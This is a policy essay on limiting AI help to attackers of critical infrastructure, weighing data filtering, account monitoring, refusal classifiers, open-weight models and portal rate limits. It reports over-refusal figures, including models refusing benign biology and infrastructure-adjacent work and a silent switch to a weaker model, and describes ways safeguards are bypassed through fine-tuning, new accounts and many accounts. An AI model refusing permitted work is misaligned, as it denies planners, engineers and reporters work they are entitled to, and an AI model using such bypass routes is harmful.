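A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from scratch. For some of them, they removed about 8 percent of the documents because these contained terms linked to dangerous biology. These models knew much less about that subject than the others but did as well on unrelated tests. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power for training.

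The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while a few hundred are usually enough to undo other safeguards. Filtering may be less resistant to fine-tuning in other kinds of models. In October 2026, AISI found it effective in open-weight protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

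The more serious limit for infrastructure records is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, as a search tool would supply it. An AI agent can rank a state's water plants without having learned about them in training, because it can look up the records when someone asks, including those published after its training ended. Fable 5.1's knowledge stops in June 2026, but an agent built on it could read a new report the day an agency posts it.

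Filtering could remove the engineering knowledge that helps a model interpret those records, but that knowledge is why utilities want the model. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviors, and planning an attack on a water plant is a narrow use of a broad field.

### Account monitoring and identity checks

Of these safeguards, only monitoring can track how requests combine over time. A developer that reviews an account's activity over several weeks might notice that the customer has asked about the layout, staffing and repairs of one site, even if each question looked harmless on its own.

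It also makes repeated attempts risky. The attacker above has a 7 percent chance of success per attempt and a 50 percent chance over ten. If each failed attempt had a one in five chance of getting the account closed, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall to about 25 percent. That assumes the attacker couldn't open another account or switch to another company. Anthropic's policy forbids using a new account to get around a ban, but Anthropic also has to detect the new account.

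Bengio and colleagues warn that some misuse is difficult to detect and that enforcement can hinder beneficial research. They were writing about AI safety research, but enforcement could just as easily hinder a reporter who spends weeks asking about one unsafe dam. A company that monitors use also keeps a record of what the reporter is investigating.

After an attack, investigators might want records of what the attacker asked an AI model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. If a plotter did his research three months before an attack, a company that deleted all data after 30 days would have no record of it to give the police. Keeping data longer would help investigators, but it would also expose more innocent people's questions to leaks and subpoenas.

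Some developers relax their safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic runs such programs for the life sciences and computer security. A similar program for infrastructure could let a utility's planners do work that the developer blocks for everyone else. The developer would decide who gets access, as the regulator does for restricted US power grid data, and the program would probably favor the same people. A large utility can prove who it is and why it needs access, but a resident or a freelance reporter may lack credentials the developer recognizes.

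### Refusals as a cost to planners, engineers and journalists

Safeguards also block legitimate work. Developers tend to report how often this happens as a share of all requests, which makes the problem look small. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 percent of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered its classifiers. When a request does trigger them, an older, weaker model answers it, and the user gets a notice.

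According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of questions in the restricted subjects of biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, it refused about 35 percent, and it wrongly classified some science questions. The evaluators found the switch to the weaker model in a separate log, not in the response. A planner who left an agent running overnight could therefore miss that a weaker model had done part of the work.

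These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. If one session in 100 concerned infrastructure and a classifier blocked 35 percent of those, the overall block rate would be only 0.35 percent. Most customers would hardly notice, but infrastructure engineers would look for another supplier. A developer that wanted to show how blocking affects different users would publish the rate for each profession or subject.

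*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models received biological sequences, some for toxins and some benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the benign sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of the sequences. Sonnet 5 was about twice as likely to refuse a toxin as a benign sequence, but it would still have refused a researcher with harmless material more than a third of the time.

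Anthropic deliberately accepts that its classifiers will block some benign uses. It says Fable 5.1's will continue to do so because the model is so capable, though they will block fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

If a developer added infrastructure to the restricted subjects, the safeguards might block an engineer who is checking whether two power lines share a bridge, a weakness that led to Berlin losing its backup supply. They might also block a county planner who wants to know which nursing homes depend on one substation, or a journalist comparing the inspection dates of dams. All three are looking for weak points to get them fixed or to prepare for a failure.

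A model's refusal is still less harmful than withdrawing the records. If the model refuses, the planner can read the records herself or try another company's model, but neither option will help her if the agency has withdrawn the records.

### Open-weight models and borrowed time

All of these safeguards except filtering depend on the developer controlling the model or how people use it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), no company monitors accounts or screens answers, and users can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The developer can ask websites to remove modified versions, but that stops only casual users.

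Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, though estimates vary with what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026 and six to seven months in cyber skills. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune models for public tests, so the eight-to-ten-month figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

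The open models also refuse fewer requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models in the comparison.

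In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment that comes close to the danger the Pentagon described. The newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows where the fault is, so these fixes revealed weaknesses that users' browsers still had, the kind of detail RAND wanted to protect. Safeguards in closed models would not have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 was an open model. The developers could protect users by publishing fixes later or shipping them sooner. The result doesn't apply directly to power plants, because an agent can't test an attack on a plant as it can on a browser.

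The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models also reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Supporters of open models reply that defenders use them too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

Safeguards in closed models therefore give defenders time. AISI points out that defenders with access to the most capable closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A few months is enough to fix software or review a set of records, but not to lay a second power cable. Open-weight models can already find and sort public documents, so safeguards in closed models do not delay that use.

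Restricting a record works whatever model the attacker uses, because even an open-weight model can't read a file that nobody outside the agency has. Restriction fails when copies or substitutes exist, as they did after the Department of Homeland Security closed its map portal, and even the best safeguards in a closed model won't make a public file secret again.

### Logins, rate limits and logs on public portals

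An agency can restrict access to records without withdrawing them by requiring a free login, limiting how many records each account can view in a day, and logging which records each account views. Residents can still read about a nearby plant, but copying the whole database takes much longer.

Suppose a portal holds 12,000 records and lets each account view 50 a day. A resident who wants to read five will not reach the limit. An agent would need 240 days to copy everything with one account, but less than three with 100 accounts. The limit therefore works only if accounts take some effort to create, for example because each one needs a separate phone number. The agency should also look for groups of accounts that work through the database together.

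A login may also keep the records out of some training data. Anthropic says its training-data crawler follows websites' instructions to automated visitors and doesn't access pages that require a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA. This practice covers only Anthropic's own crawler. A person could still log in and have an agent read the pages, and a hostile intelligence service would ignore the websites' instructions.

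An agency could block all automated visitors, but then a resident couldn't ask an AI agent to check the accident history of a nearby plant. Limiting the volume of requests makes more sense than banning agents, because a few questions from one person are harmless whether she or her software opens the pages.

The logs could also supply some of the missing evidence about what attackers read. If a portal kept its logs for a year, the police could check after an attack whether anyone had looked up the site, and the agency could publish how often they found a lookup. Attackers may use false names or get the information elsewhere, so one check that found nothing wouldn't prove much, but several dozen would suggest that the portal wasn't an important source.

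Some readers are understandably nervous about having their access logged. A plant worker who suspects that her employer is hiding an accident may not want a government file showing that she looked it up. The agency could let anyone read a few records a day without logging in and require an account to read more. It could also delete the logs on a fixed schedule and release them only under a court order.

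Rate limits would also have stopped the volunteers who copied the federal map layers before the portal closed. Researchers need whole datasets too, so an agency that limits bulk copying should offer another way to get them. It could give the full database to anyone who identifies themselves, without asking for a reason or requiring a non-disclosure agreement like the one for US grid data. Recipients could then publish what they found.

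### How the approaches compare

| | Withdrawal and gating | Portal controls | Refusals and classifiers | Account monitoring and identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The restricted record, for people and all AI models, but not copies or substitutes | Bulk copying from one portal | Requests to one developer's model, whatever the source of the information | One developer's customers, over many requests |
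| Who bears the cost | Residents, researchers, reporters and planners | People who need bulk data or want to read anonymously | Specialists whose work resembles an attacker's | All customers, who lose some privacy, and people without credentials |
| Trace for investigators | Withdrawal leaves none, while gating leaves applications and agreements | A log of what each account viewed | Blocked requests, if the developer keeps them | Account history, until the developer deletes it |
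| How easily reversed | Quickly in principle, though agencies took years to reopen pipeline and dam data | Within days | Within days for a closed model | Within days for one account |
| Who decides | The agency or company that holds the record | The agency that runs the portal | The AI developer | The AI developer |
| Who can appeal | A requester can usually appeal to the agency and then go to court | A user can complain or file a records request | A user can complain to the developer | A customer can ask the developer to reconsider or apply for verified access |

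The last two rows show a serious weakness of model-level safeguards. When a US agency withholds a record, it has to cite a law, and a court can overrule it, as the Supreme Court did over the Navy's explosives maps. An AI developer can stop its model from helping any user with a subject overnight. Anthropic's policy lets people report problems and apply for adjusted safeguards, but it mentions no appeal outside the company. If most people come to read public records through a few companies' models, those companies' rules could affect public access as much as the law does.

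The row on reversal leaves out the two decisions that nobody can reverse, publishing a record and publishing a model's weights. That is a reason to review both carefully beforehand, since an agency or developer that was too cautious can still publish later.

### Which to put first

Restriction is easier to justify than model safeguards when the details are new and rare. If an inspector finds a serious fault in a dam and nobody outside the agency has the report, withholding the details until the fault is repaired protects the dam against any attacker who relies on documents, whatever software they use. It also doesn't require an AI company to guess its users' motives. The public temporarily loses access to one passage and can challenge the decision in court.

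The case for safeguards is stronger than the case for restrictions when information is already widespread. Withdrawing one of several sources barely hinders an AI agent, and the agency can't withdraw a private map or a foreign satellite image. A safeguard can act when a model is used to combine information from these sources, whoever published it. Safeguards are also useful against careless attackers, who are common in court records. Someone who discusses an attack with an informant may well discuss it with a chatbot under his own name. The model can then refuse to help, and the developer can close the account and alert the police. This argument depends on safeguards being able to recognize infrastructure profiling, and no developer appears to have published a test of whether they can.

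The two approaches also work together, but how much each contributes depends on the information. Suppose half of all attackers use closed models, whose safeguards stop half of their attempts, and the other half use open-weight models without safeguards. Suppose also that an agent can find anything public and has a 20 percent chance of finding a surviving copy of a withdrawn record. The table gives the share of attackers who would get what they need.

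| | Rare item with one source | Common fact with four sources |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| One source withdrawn | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards in closed models | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 15% | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Withdrawal provides most of the protection for the rare item, and safeguards add a little. Withdrawing the common fact provides no protection and still deprives the public of a source. Safeguards help in both cases, but only against people who use closed models, so their value shrinks as more attackers switch to open ones.

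Governments and developers would have to cooperate on safeguards without exposing sensitive information. A list of sensitive sites from a government agency would help a developer block requests about them, but it would also help an attacker who obtained it. The agency could more safely describe categories of sensitive information, such as unrepaired faults or rankings of sites by expected deaths, and let the developer test its safeguards on fictional utilities.

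Agencies can also use the lag between closed and open-weight models to decide what to restrict. When a developer releases a much better closed model, an agency could have its staff use it on the agency's public records, including the combinations that seem most likely to matter. On the estimates above, the agency would have roughly four to ten months before an open-weight model could do the same without supervision. In that time it could restrict the few details that made a real difference, ask infrastructure owners to repair the weaknesses those details expose, and leave the rest public.
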